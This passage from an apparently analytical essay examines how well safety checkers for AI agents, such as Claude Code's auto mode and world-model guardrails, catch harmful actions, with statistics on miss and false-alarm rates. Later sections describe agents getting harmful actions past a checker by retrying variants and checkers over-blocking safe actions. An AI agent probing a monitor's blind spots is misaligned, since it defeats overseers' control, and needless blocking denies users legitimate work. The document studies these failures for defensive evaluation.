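The models often had fairly high overall accuracy even when they missed many of the risky actions, which can happen when most actions are safe. Several models' recall fell sharply after the first action. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, was one of the exceptions, and its recall stayed comparatively stable when it predicted later risks directly.

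Some of this decline may have little to do with judging consequences. A model must predict what the agent will do before it can say whether the agent's fifth action will break a rule. The scoring is also strict about timing. A model that correctly predicts a violation but places it one action too early is scored with a false alarm on one action and a miss on the next.

The researchers also tested the checkers on live runs with four different agents. Each agent worked without a world model, with a world model it could consult, and with one that could block its actions. In the office tasks, blocking improved every agent's safety score, a 0-to-100 measure of how well it followed the rules. In the household tasks, blocking raised the share of runs with a confirmed safe success from 20% to 33% for Gemini 3.7 Flash but lowered it for the other three agents. Blocking also used about six times as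 many tokens (the units of text a model processes) in the office tasks and three times as many in the household tasks.

The study then replaced the world model's predictions with the results of running each proposed action in a copy. These are the scores for the office tasks:

| Agent | Safety, predictions | Safety, sandbox | Completion, predictions | Completion, sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1 | 84.7 | 82.4 | 78.3 |
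| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.5 | 73.8 | 77.3 | 78.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 72.2 | 82.4 | 88.2 | 89.7 |

The sandbox results made Gemini much safer but did not improve the other two agents' safety scores. The results could still have been accurate, because they cover one action at a time, and an agent that receives a correct warning about one action can still break a rule later. An agent can also get a higher safety score by getting little done. When the researchers reversed the world model's predictions, so that it approved risky actions and blocked safe ones, Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1 while its completion score fell to 13.7.

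An operator validating a checker would instead use the sandbox to find out whether each prediction was right. In one household task, an agent was supposed to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip, and the checker blocked the action. The simulator didn't allow the world model's suggested fix, which was to switch off the strip. The agent proposed pouring again, and this time the world model put the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7. The pour went ahead and failed the safety check, so the second prediction was wrong and the first rejection was probably right.

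### What auto mode's error rates measure

Many checkers have to rely on judged labels because sandboxing every action is impractical. For example, auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, replaces the prompts that ask users to approve actions. It lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without a check, and sends most other actions to a classifier. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, then decides, without running the action first, whether it is dangerous and whether the user authorised it.

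Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that its classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real dangerous actions and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

The 52 real actions come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The labels are human judgments, and the refused actions had no outcomes to check them against. The sample is also small, so the 17% miss rate (about 9 of 52) has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. It excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

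The 0.4% figure implies about 40 false alarms in 10,000 calls, but Anthropic doesn't explain how it established that the blocked calls were harmless. If it counted every blocked call as a false alarm, the real false-alarm rate could be lower, because some of those rejections may have been correct.

Even if all these rates are right, we can't calculate the checker's precision without knowing how often calls are dangerous. Suppose one call in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 10,000 calls, the checker would correctly block about 8 and wrongly block 40, for a precision of 17%. If one call in 100 is dangerous, the checker would correctly block 83 and still wrongly block about 40, for a precision of 68%.

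Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a larger test. The company hired 1,053 people for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 (89%). None of the dangerous commands ran, so the labels depend on Anthropic's judgment, which is probably reliable for commands chosen to be obviously dangerous.

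Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The actions in this comparison did run, but the severity scores are a model's judgment. Users also choose their own mode, and those who choose auto mode may give the agent different work.

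### Why another test found an 81% miss rate

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found that auto mode missed 81% of unauthorised actions. They gave Claude Code 128 requests involving the management of software systems. In each one the user's goal was clear, but the request left some doubt about which targets the agent could touch, how far the effects could spread or how much risk was acceptable. The agent made 253 changes. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the counts:

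| | Unauthorised | Authorised |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 27 | 22 |
| Auto mode allowed | 115 | 89 |

One reason for the high rate is that Ji and colleagues designed all of their requests to be ambiguous about what the user had agreed to. In most of the misses on real actions that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

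Another reason is that 93 of the 253 changes were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. We calculate from the published rates that these edits account for 51 of the 115 misses. The classifier still missed 70% of the unauthorised actions it examined. Ji and colleagues don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests used very different actions.

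An operator might be tempted to borrow one of these rates to estimate H. If a checker misses a share f of harmful actions, and 19 harmful actions got through, then:

H = 19 × (1 − f)/f

| Test | Why an action counted as dangerous | Share missed | H if the rate applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data leaks | Anthropic generated it as a leak | 5.7% of 1,000 | 314 |
| Planted commands | Anthropic chose it as clearly dangerous | 11% of 1,053 | 153 |
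| Real actions | An employee refused it or someone flagged it | 17% of 52 | 93 |
| Ambiguous requests | It went beyond what the user had authorised | 81% of 142 | 4 |

Estimates of H for the same checker range from 4 to 314, depending on the test. To choose among them, the operator would have to know what kinds of dangerous actions the agent proposes, but most of that information is missing along with the outcomes of the rejected actions.

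An operator can detect some of these errors without seeing an outcome. Whether a user authorised an action doesn't depend on what happens after it runs, so the operator can ask the user about a blocked one. Asking works less well for questions such as whether a command would have broken a server, because the user may not know either.

### When agreement between experts is good evidence

Counterfactual annotation means asking experts what would have happened if someone had made a different decision. It seems safest where the experts all agree, and De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling in missing outcomes in those cases. Their proposal relies on the agreement coming from expertise, which agreement alone doesn't show.

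Suppose H is 200 and three judges review the 500 rejected actions. Each judge flags 90% of the harmful actions but also 20% of the harmless ones. If their errors are independent, all three will flag, on average, 73% of the harmful actions (0.9³) and 0.8% of the harmless ones (0.2³). If they make identical errors, the second and third judges add no information.

| | Judged harmful by all three | Share of those that are harmful |
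|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 148 | 98% |
| Identical errors | 240 | 75% |

The judges with identical errors agree about every action, so an operator who looked only at agreement would trust them more. The AgentGuard reviewers' verdicts on the rules agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The reviewers therefore applied their criteria consistently, but they could still have shared a bias in favour of the rules.

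Agreement among experts is better evidence if they judged separately and have seen how similar cases turned out. Experienced administrators know what happens when someone erases a disk that has no backup. But if 20 of them read a command that runs an unfamiliar tool whose code they can't see, their agreement about the command's effects is very weak evidence.

### Do judges and checkers make the same mistakes?

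The main objection to judged labels is that the judge may be wrong about the same actions as the checker. Anthropic's study with planted commands provides a way to test this, because every command was dangerous and both the testers and auto mode gave a verdict on it. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. We can fill in the rest by subtraction:

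| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If we hadn't known that all the commands were dangerous and had used the testers' refusals as labels, we would have counted 143 dangerous commands. Auto mode blocked 137 of those, so we would have put its recall at 96%. Its real recall was 89%, so we would have underestimated its miss rate by more than half.

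This happened because the testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If the commands were independent, chance would produce a gap this large in only about one in 200 studies. Presumably, some of the commands looked less alarming to both people and software.

These testers were poor judges, and experts who took their time would surely have refused more of the commands. But the 17% miss rate also depends on people's judgment, because it was measured on 52 real actions that someone had noticed were dangerous. If auto mode tends to miss the same dangerous actions that people miss, its real miss rate is higher than 17%.

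Ji and colleagues' labels raise the same concern. According to BestHub, Claude Opus labelled the actions, people verified the labels, and auto mode's classifier runs on a related model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, errors shared by the two models would make auto mode look better, because the judge would overlook some of the same unauthorised actions as the classifier. Shared errors therefore can't explain why the miss rate was as high as 81%, though a judge that was too strict about authorisation could.

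Shared errors can also hide needless rejections. The model that decided from the conversation alone blocked 62% of the safe twins in Wu and colleagues' tests. A similar model reviewing those rejections from the same text would probably uphold most of them, which would make the checker's precision look high.

Giving the judge different evidence may help much more than using a different model as the judge. Wu and colleagues also tried a weaker model, and it blocked 54% of the safe twins. When they showed the two models the observed effects, the share of safe twins blocked fell to 1% for the original model and 5% for the weaker one. A judge that sees what an action did in a sandbox is therefore less likely to repeat the mistakes of a checker that had to predict the effects. Even with this evidence, a third of the dangerous tasks ended in harm with the weaker model.

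### Correcting a judge with a few real outcomes

If the operator knows how often a judge is wrong, there is a simple correction. Let h be the true harm rate among the rejected actions, j the share that the judge calls harmful, s the share of harmful actions that the judge recognises, and c the share of harmless actions that the judge correctly calls harmless. Then:

j = s × h + (1 − c) × (1 − h)

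h = (j + c − 1)/(s + c − 1)

If H is 200, a judge who recognises 90% of harmful actions and 80% of harmless ones will call 240 of the 500 harmful, so j is 0.48. The formula gives h = 0.28/0.7, or 40%, which is correct.

The formula works only if s and c are right for the rejected actions. If the operator measures s on the 19 harmful actions that the checker accepted, a judge that tends to make the same mistakes as the checker will do badly, because the checker missed all of them. If the judge recognises only half, s is 0.5, the formula gives h = 0.28/0.3, or 93%, and the operator would estimate H at 467.

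A safer method is to get real outcomes for a random sample of the rejected actions, either by running them in sandbox copies or by releasing them. Suppose the operator runs 25 actions, of which the judge called 12 harmful and 10 actually do harm. The judge overcounted by 2, or 8% of the sample. Subtracting 8% of the 500 rejected actions, which is 40, from the judge's total of 240 gives an estimate of 200 harmful actions.

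This is the doubly robust estimator with the judge's verdicts in place of the model's predictions, so it is right on average no matter how bad the judge is. With this judge, the standard error is about 38, compared with 48 for the 25 outcomes alone. To get the same precision without a judge, the operator would have to run about 38 actions instead of 25. If the judge called every rejected action harmful, the standard error would stay at 48.

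The sample can't include actions that are too dangerous to release and that a sandbox copy can't reproduce, such as a large payment to a stranger. For those, the operator has only the judge's verdict and has to assume that the judge is as accurate about them as about testable actions.

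## Whether outcomes of accepted actions are enough for safety

An operator who cares only about safety might not need the missing outcomes. Only actions that run can do damage, and the operator sees what those do. In the running example, 19 of the 9,500 accepted actions did harm. If the agent, its tasks and the checker stay the same, the next 10,000 proposals should lead to 19 more harms, give or take about four. This forecast is the same whether H is 0 or 500.

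Wrong rejections lose the operator useful work, but the loss has a limit. At the earlier figure of $50 per harmless action, 500 wrong rejections would cost $25,000. A rejection can also do harm, such as when the checker blocks a security update, but the operator can observe what follows and add that harm to the total.

This is a strong argument. An insurer, for example, can use the log to find out how much damage this agent does under this checker. The argument is weaker when the harm is very rare or when conditions change.

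### Models that err on the side of caution

Guaranteed safe AI, the design with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, also treats the two kinds of error differently. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to overestimate the range of possible outcomes. If even the worst outcome in that range is acceptable, the action is safe. The model can be much too pessimistic about other actions without weakening this guarantee.

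For example, a model with no information about a program could assume that the program might change any file it has permission to change. If the program can write only to a temporary folder, the checker can still let it run. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people similarly. The model lists a set of things a person might do, without predicting which one they will do, and the verifier checks the specification against each.

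Outcomes of accepted actions can show that such a model's limits on the chance of harm are too low. Suppose the model puts that chance at no more than 0.1% for every accepted action. If that is correct, 9,500 runs should produce at most 9.5 harms on average, and the chance of 19 or more would be below 1%. If 19 or more did occur, the operator could reject the model's limits without knowing the outcome of any rejected action.

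### A bound on the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, work out how cautious a checker has to be when several theories of the world fit the data. They imagine a committee in which each member has a different theory and one is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee uses the highest harm probability that any member gives, its estimate can't be lower than the true one, whereas a majority vote could overrule the member who is right.

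Some theories are more plausible than others, so the method weights them using Bayes' rule:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory)

P(theory) is the prior, the probability given to the theory before seeing any data. The checker ranks the theories by their updated probabilities. It keeps a theory if that theory has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. It then uses the highest harm probability among the theories it has kept. Here is an invented example for one action:

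| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance that the action does harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% |
| B | 8% | 5% |
| C | 2% | 60% |

The weighted average chance of harm is 2.5%, so a checker that compared the average with a 10% limit would let the action run. With α at 0.01, theory C stays on the list and the checker blocks the action. If α is 0.05, C is removed, the highest remaining figure is 5%, and the action runs.

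The guarantee depends on the true theory staying on the list. Let w be its current probability. After a new observation z, Bayes' rule multiplies w by P_true(z)/P_avg(z), where P_avg is the average prediction of all the theories, weighted by their current probabilities. It therefore multiplies 1/w by P_avg(z)/P_true(z). Since z really occurs with probability P_true(z), the average multiplier is

Σ P_true(z) × P_avg(z)/P_true(z) = Σ P_avg(z) ≤ 1

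where the sums cover every observation that is possible under the true theory. On average, then, 1/w never rises. Bengio and colleagues compare it to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If the price had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, an investor could plan to sell at that point and expect a profit. So there is at most a 5% chance that w ever falls to a twentieth of its starting value.

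With probability at least 1 − δ, w stays above δ times the true theory's prior. If α is smaller than that product, the true theory stays on the list, and the checker's estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm at every step. With a prior of 1% and a δ of 5%, α would have to be below 0.0005.

This result doesn't require the data to be a random sample, so it applies to a checker's log. Suppose two theories make the same predictions about every action that runs, but only one predicts harm from deleting logs. Each new outcome changes their probabilities by the same factor, so if the odds between them start at four to one, they stay there however many actions run. If α is low enough, both theories stay on the list and the checker keeps blocking log deletions. The bound is valid without the outcomes of those deletions, but the checker's data never show whether blocking them was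 necessary.

(The paper also has a simpler result for independent observations from a fixed source, in which the true theory eventually dominates. That result requires every theory to predict the observations differently, which two theories that disagree only about blocked actions do not.)

The bound also requires the true theory to be on the original list with a prior above zero. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned commentary, objects that confirming this would mean checking the world model itself, which is the problem the guarantee was supposed to solve. That seems right. Bengio and colleagues note that, in the simpler setting, if the true theory is missing from the list, the probabilities can still settle on the theories closest to it. But "closest" here means closest in predicting the observations, so such a theory could be badly wrong about actions that never ran.

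Bengio and colleagues tested their checkers on a simulated agent that chooses among ten options for up to 25 turns. A reward above a certain limit causes an explosion, which ends the episode. With α near 0, the checkers rejected almost everything, so the agent caused few explosions but earned little reward. With α near 1, they rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. The agent started with 1,024 equally likely theories, so a 95% guarantee would have required α to be below about 0.00005.

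They also measured how often the cautious estimate was at least as high as the true probability of harm. At large values of α, this happened far more often than the theory guarantees. But for options with a 50% chance of causing an explosion, the estimate was usually too low. The overall rate was high because of the less dangerous options, which are the kind a checker accepts.

### LawZero's predictor

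Bengio is scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit that is developing a predictor called Scientist AI. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes using it to judge whether other AI systems' actions may cause harm and to block those that may. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), gives the formal argument for the predictor's safety.

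Their guardrail predicts the probability of harm, p, if the system releases an answer and if it withholds it. It then calculates how much releasing the answer raises the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)). A rise from 1% to 2% counts as 0.70, and a rise from 0.001% to 0.002% counts as 0.69, so doubling a small risk counts about the same however small it is. The guardrail withholds the answer if the rise in log-odds reaches a threshold.

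The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

If randomly initialised predictors are grouped by their training loss, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 100, the chance that the trained predictor is dangerous would be at most one in ten million. The paper acknowledges that nobody can calculate R or C directly in practice, but it argues that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In one illustration, a predictor has to make 10,000 particular errors, each with a 1% chance. If the errors were independent, the chance of making them all would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

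This argument addresses predictors that misreport risk to bring about some result. The training rules forbid selecting a predictor for the consequences of its answers, so an operator can't choose between versions by their errors after deployment. An operator who followed those rules would not favor a checker because it blocked every action that was hard to predict.

The theorem doesn't cover mistakes caused by a lack of data. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues define danger relative to the best inference from the available data, and they leave open whether those data are enough to recognise the hazards. The predictor won't collect the missing outcomes either, because according to Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues in *The Scientist AI*, it runs no experiments and seeks no knowledge beyond what it can deduce from past data.

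The guardrail also relies on the assumption that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. For a system that acts, according to the paper, designers need some other safe default, and they must check separately that many individually acceptable releases don't add up to an unacceptable risk. In the simulation with explosions, for example, a 10% risk on each of 25 turns would make an explosion 93% likely.

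### Harm too rare to appear in the log

Suppose none of the 9,500 accepted actions had done any harm. If the true harm rate is r, the chance of seeing no harm in n actions is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest harm rate still reasonably consistent with the record, which is about 3/n when r is small. For 9,500 actions, that is 0.03%, or about one in 3,000.

That may be good enough for harms like broken builds or a few hours of lost work. But if the harm is a $10 million disaster, a rate of 0.03% means an expected loss of about $3,000 per action run, while a typical action earns $50. The operator would need about 3 million clean runs to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, which would take six years at 9,500 runs a week.

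Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening. They say its failure rate is then probably below one per million miles. "Probably" is loose here, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without a failure. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the result may no longer hold if other drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars.

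Combining safeguards lets engineers show very low failure rates with fewer tests. If a checker and a backup system each fail in at most one case in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both will fail in at most one case in a million. Showing that each fails this rarely takes about 3,000 tests of each safeguard, with no failures. The operator can test the backup system by practising restores, and the checker by sending it planted dangerous commands that will never run. But the failures are not independent if one command erases a disk and its backups together, because the backups then fail whenever the checker misses that command.

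The missing outcomes are only part of this problem, because even an operator who used no checker and saw every outcome would need millions of runs to measure a one-in-a-million risk. If the checker works, it blocks most of the disasters the agent proposes, so the accepted actions contain even less evidence about them.

### A different agent

The forecast of 19 more harms assumed that the agent stays the same. Suppose the operator replaces it with one whose next 10,000 proposals include 1,000 harmful ones, and that the checker's recall carries over. The number of harmful actions that get through is then

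1,000 × 19/(H + 19)

| H for the old agent | Recall | Harmful actions let through |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1,000 |
| 19 | 50% | 500 |
| 100 | 84% | 160 |
| 200 | 91% | 87 |
| 500 | 96% | 37 |

The accepted data from the old agent were identical in every row.

The operator could introduce the new agent gradually and watch the outcomes. If the checker stops none of the harmful proposals, about ten of the first 100 proposals will do harm, and the problem will be obvious within a day. If recall is 91%, about one will do harm. This approach is sensible when the harms are recoverable, but the operator still learns how well the checker works by letting it miss harmful actions.

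Recall may not carry over to a new agent either, since that agent can propose new kinds of harm. *OSGuard* tested how well several guard models labelled actions as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. All of them did relatively well on ordinary actions, and one labelled them all correctly. On actions from a system set up to make unsafe proposals, two guards were right only 35% and 57% of the time. An operator who had tested those two only on an ordinary agent would have greatly overestimated their accuracy on that system's actions.

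### What caution costs

A cautious model is useful only if it can recognise some actions as safe. Critics of guaranteed safe AI make this objection about computer code. Suppose an agent writes a program that might contain a hidden security flaw. If the world model can't distinguish flawed code from sound code, making it more cautious doesn't change that, and it can only block nearly all the code or let nearly all of it run.

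For example, suppose one program in 1,000 has a flaw that the model can't detect. The model has to give all 1,000 the same risk, 0.1%. If the checker's limit is 0.01%, it will block all of them, including the 999 good ones, and the agent can't deliver any code. At $50 per good program, this costs about $50,000, which is worthwhile if the flaw would cost $1 million but not if it would cost $1,000.

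Critics conclude that the world model would have to be nearly as capable as the agent. Supporters reply that it only has to predict what the safety specification covers. For instance, showing that an agent can't send data outside a sealed machine doesn't require understanding every program the agent writes. This approach works for restrictions on access, but it helps less when people want to use one of those programs on a live system. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough for an accurate model to exist. That may be true, but people would still need a way to recognise an accurate model.

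Lost usefulness can also become a safety problem. Dai and Wang, whose safety rules sometimes prevent legitimate work, consider the main remaining challenge to be helping the agent continue safely after a rule intervenes. People who keep losing work to a checker will look for ways around it. Suppose they override a tenth of its 500 rejections, chosen roughly at random. That adds about 20 harms if H is 200, more than doubling the total, but none if H is 0. An operator deciding how strictly to forbid overrides would therefore want to know H, even if they cared only about safety.

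### Agents that search for the model's mistakes

Suppose 99.9% of the actions a model approves are safe. An agent has 20,000 ways to do a job that the model would approve, and 20 of them are harmful. If the agent picks one at random, the risk of harm is 0.1%. But suppose those 20 are also the fastest, because they skip a slow backup step. An agent that always picks the fastest approved method will then choose a harmful one every time, even though the model's accuracy hasn't changed.

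Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this problem as Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. They apply it to safety specifications, but a risk score can have the same problem. Bengio and colleagues include among their open problems how to ensure that an agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the system that estimates its risk.

An agent can get a harmful action past the checker without intending to deceive it, because trying again after a rejection is a simple form of search. The household agent described earlier got its water-pouring approved on a second attempt. If a checker misses 8.7% of harmful actions, as ours does when H is 200, and an agent tries ten harmful variants with independent chances of approval, at least one will get through 60% of the time. Variants of one action are usually too similar for their chances to be independent,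 which lowers that figure, but an agent that learns from each rejection could raise it.

An agent may also take an approval to mean more than it does. In a case from *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, an agent preparing to dispute a video's removal received a risk forecast of zero. It took this as confirmation that it had met all the procedural conditions and went ahead with its original plan.

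Harms found by search eventually appear in the log because the actions run, but the earlier record gives little warning of them. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI had ChatGPT tested for months before its release, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

### From tested actions to untested ones

Even if the outcomes of accepted actions aren't enough on their own, they might still justify trusting the same model about rejected actions. People often make this kind of inference. For example, they don't need to drop a particular piano from a roof to know that it would be dangerous.

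Some useful evidence comes from accidents that happen regardless of what the checker predicts, such as disk failures, power cuts during updates and users deleting the wrong folder. If a model correctly forecasts what a server does after its disk fails, that is some evidence that it can forecast what would happen if an agent erased the disk. Bengio and colleagues formalize this idea in their 2026 paper by requiring that the mechanism behind every future event also governed some past event.

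An operator can often divide a prediction into parts and look for evidence about each. Suppose the checker blocks the deletion of a configuration folder because it predicts that a payment service will crash. Accepted deletions show that the command removes folders. The service's records show that it reads this folder every hour, and last year's disk failure showed that it crashes when the folder is missing. If each of these three parts is 95% certain and their errors are independent, the whole prediction is about 86% certain, even though nobody has run the blocked command.

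This argument is weakest where the uncontrolled events differ from the action. Old disks fail more often than new ones, and administrators may have moved important data off them. A model could learn from those failures that losing a disk does little harm, and then wrongly approve an agent's request to erase a new one. Bengio and colleagues also concede that their predictor could be overconfident about some questions, and compare this to an established scientific theory that fails under conditions nobody had tested.

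### Physical laws and learned patterns

The kind of model makes a difference to how far its record extends. Suppose a checker limits a delivery robot to 2 metres per second, and the operator wants to know how far the robot would travel while braking from 4. With steady friction, the braking distance is

d = v²/(2μg)

where v is the speed, g is 9.8 m/s² and μ measures the grip of the tyres. If μ is 0.5, the distances are 0.10 m from a speed of 1 m/s, 0.23 m from 1.5 m/s and 0.41 m from 2 m/s. A straight line fitted to those three points is never wrong by more than 2 cm, so on permitted speeds it looks about as good as the formula. At 4 m/s, the line predicts 1.01 m and the formula 1.63 m.

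The operator has good reason to trust the formula, because people have tested the laws behind it on many other objects and at much higher speeds. The operator needs the permitted runs only to estimate μ. A learned model might arrive at the same curve, but its accuracy below 2 m/s wouldn't show that it had. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that many machine-learning methods give wrong answers with high confidence in new situations. They rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide, with learned black-box simulators near the bottom and models verified against physical laws near the top. They also note that about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

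Physical models can fail too. The formula doesn't account for the robot tipping over at 4 m/s or meeting a wet floor. The Pulse simulator is built on human physiology, but tests on sepsis patients still showed errors in its sodium and glucose levels. A model based on known laws is more trustworthy only where those laws cover everything that matters and the inputs are measured correctly.

For software, the closest equivalent to a physical law is the documented behaviour of the operating system. A checker can use that to predict which files a simple deletion command will remove, but it has to learn from data what a language model will type at a password prompt or how a customer will react to an email.

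### Evidence that a model's accuracy carries over

Evidence can raise confidence that a model is right about rejected actions only if a model that was wrong about them would be less likely to produce that evidence. More outcomes of the same kind from accepted actions rarely meet this condition.

A better test imitates the jump from accepted to rejected actions. The operator trains a copy of the world model only on actions that scored below 0.5, then uses it to predict the harm rates at higher scores. The operator can check these predictions against the log for scores up to 0.7. In the band from 0.6 to 0.7, 4% of actions did harm. The rejected actions are about as far above this band as it is above the highest band used in training. If 80% of the models that are accurate about rejected actions would pass this test, and only 20% of the others would, passing raises a 50% confidence in the model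 to 80%.

An operator shouldn't assume that predictions learned from accepted actions will hold for rejected ones. The credit models trained on a lender's usual customers worked well on other applicants, but the heart models failed on untested patients. The checker's test isn't very demanding either, because the band between 0.6 and 0.7 contains only 8 harms, so any predicted harm rate from about 2% to 8% would fit.

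The most convincing evidence would come from rejected actions themselves. If the operator ran a random sample of the 400 that affect only their own machine in sandbox copies, and the model's predictions, recorded beforehand, were accurate for both harmful and harmless actions, that would justify trusting its predictions about the rest of the 400. The other 100 affect people and outside systems that the copies leave out. For those, the operator could train a model with no data on small refunds, or another kind of outside action that sometimes runs, and test whether it predicts the outcomes of that kind of action. Success would be some evidence that the model can predict the outcomes of large payments to strangers, though a stranger who receives $50,000 may behave very differently from a customer who receives $20.
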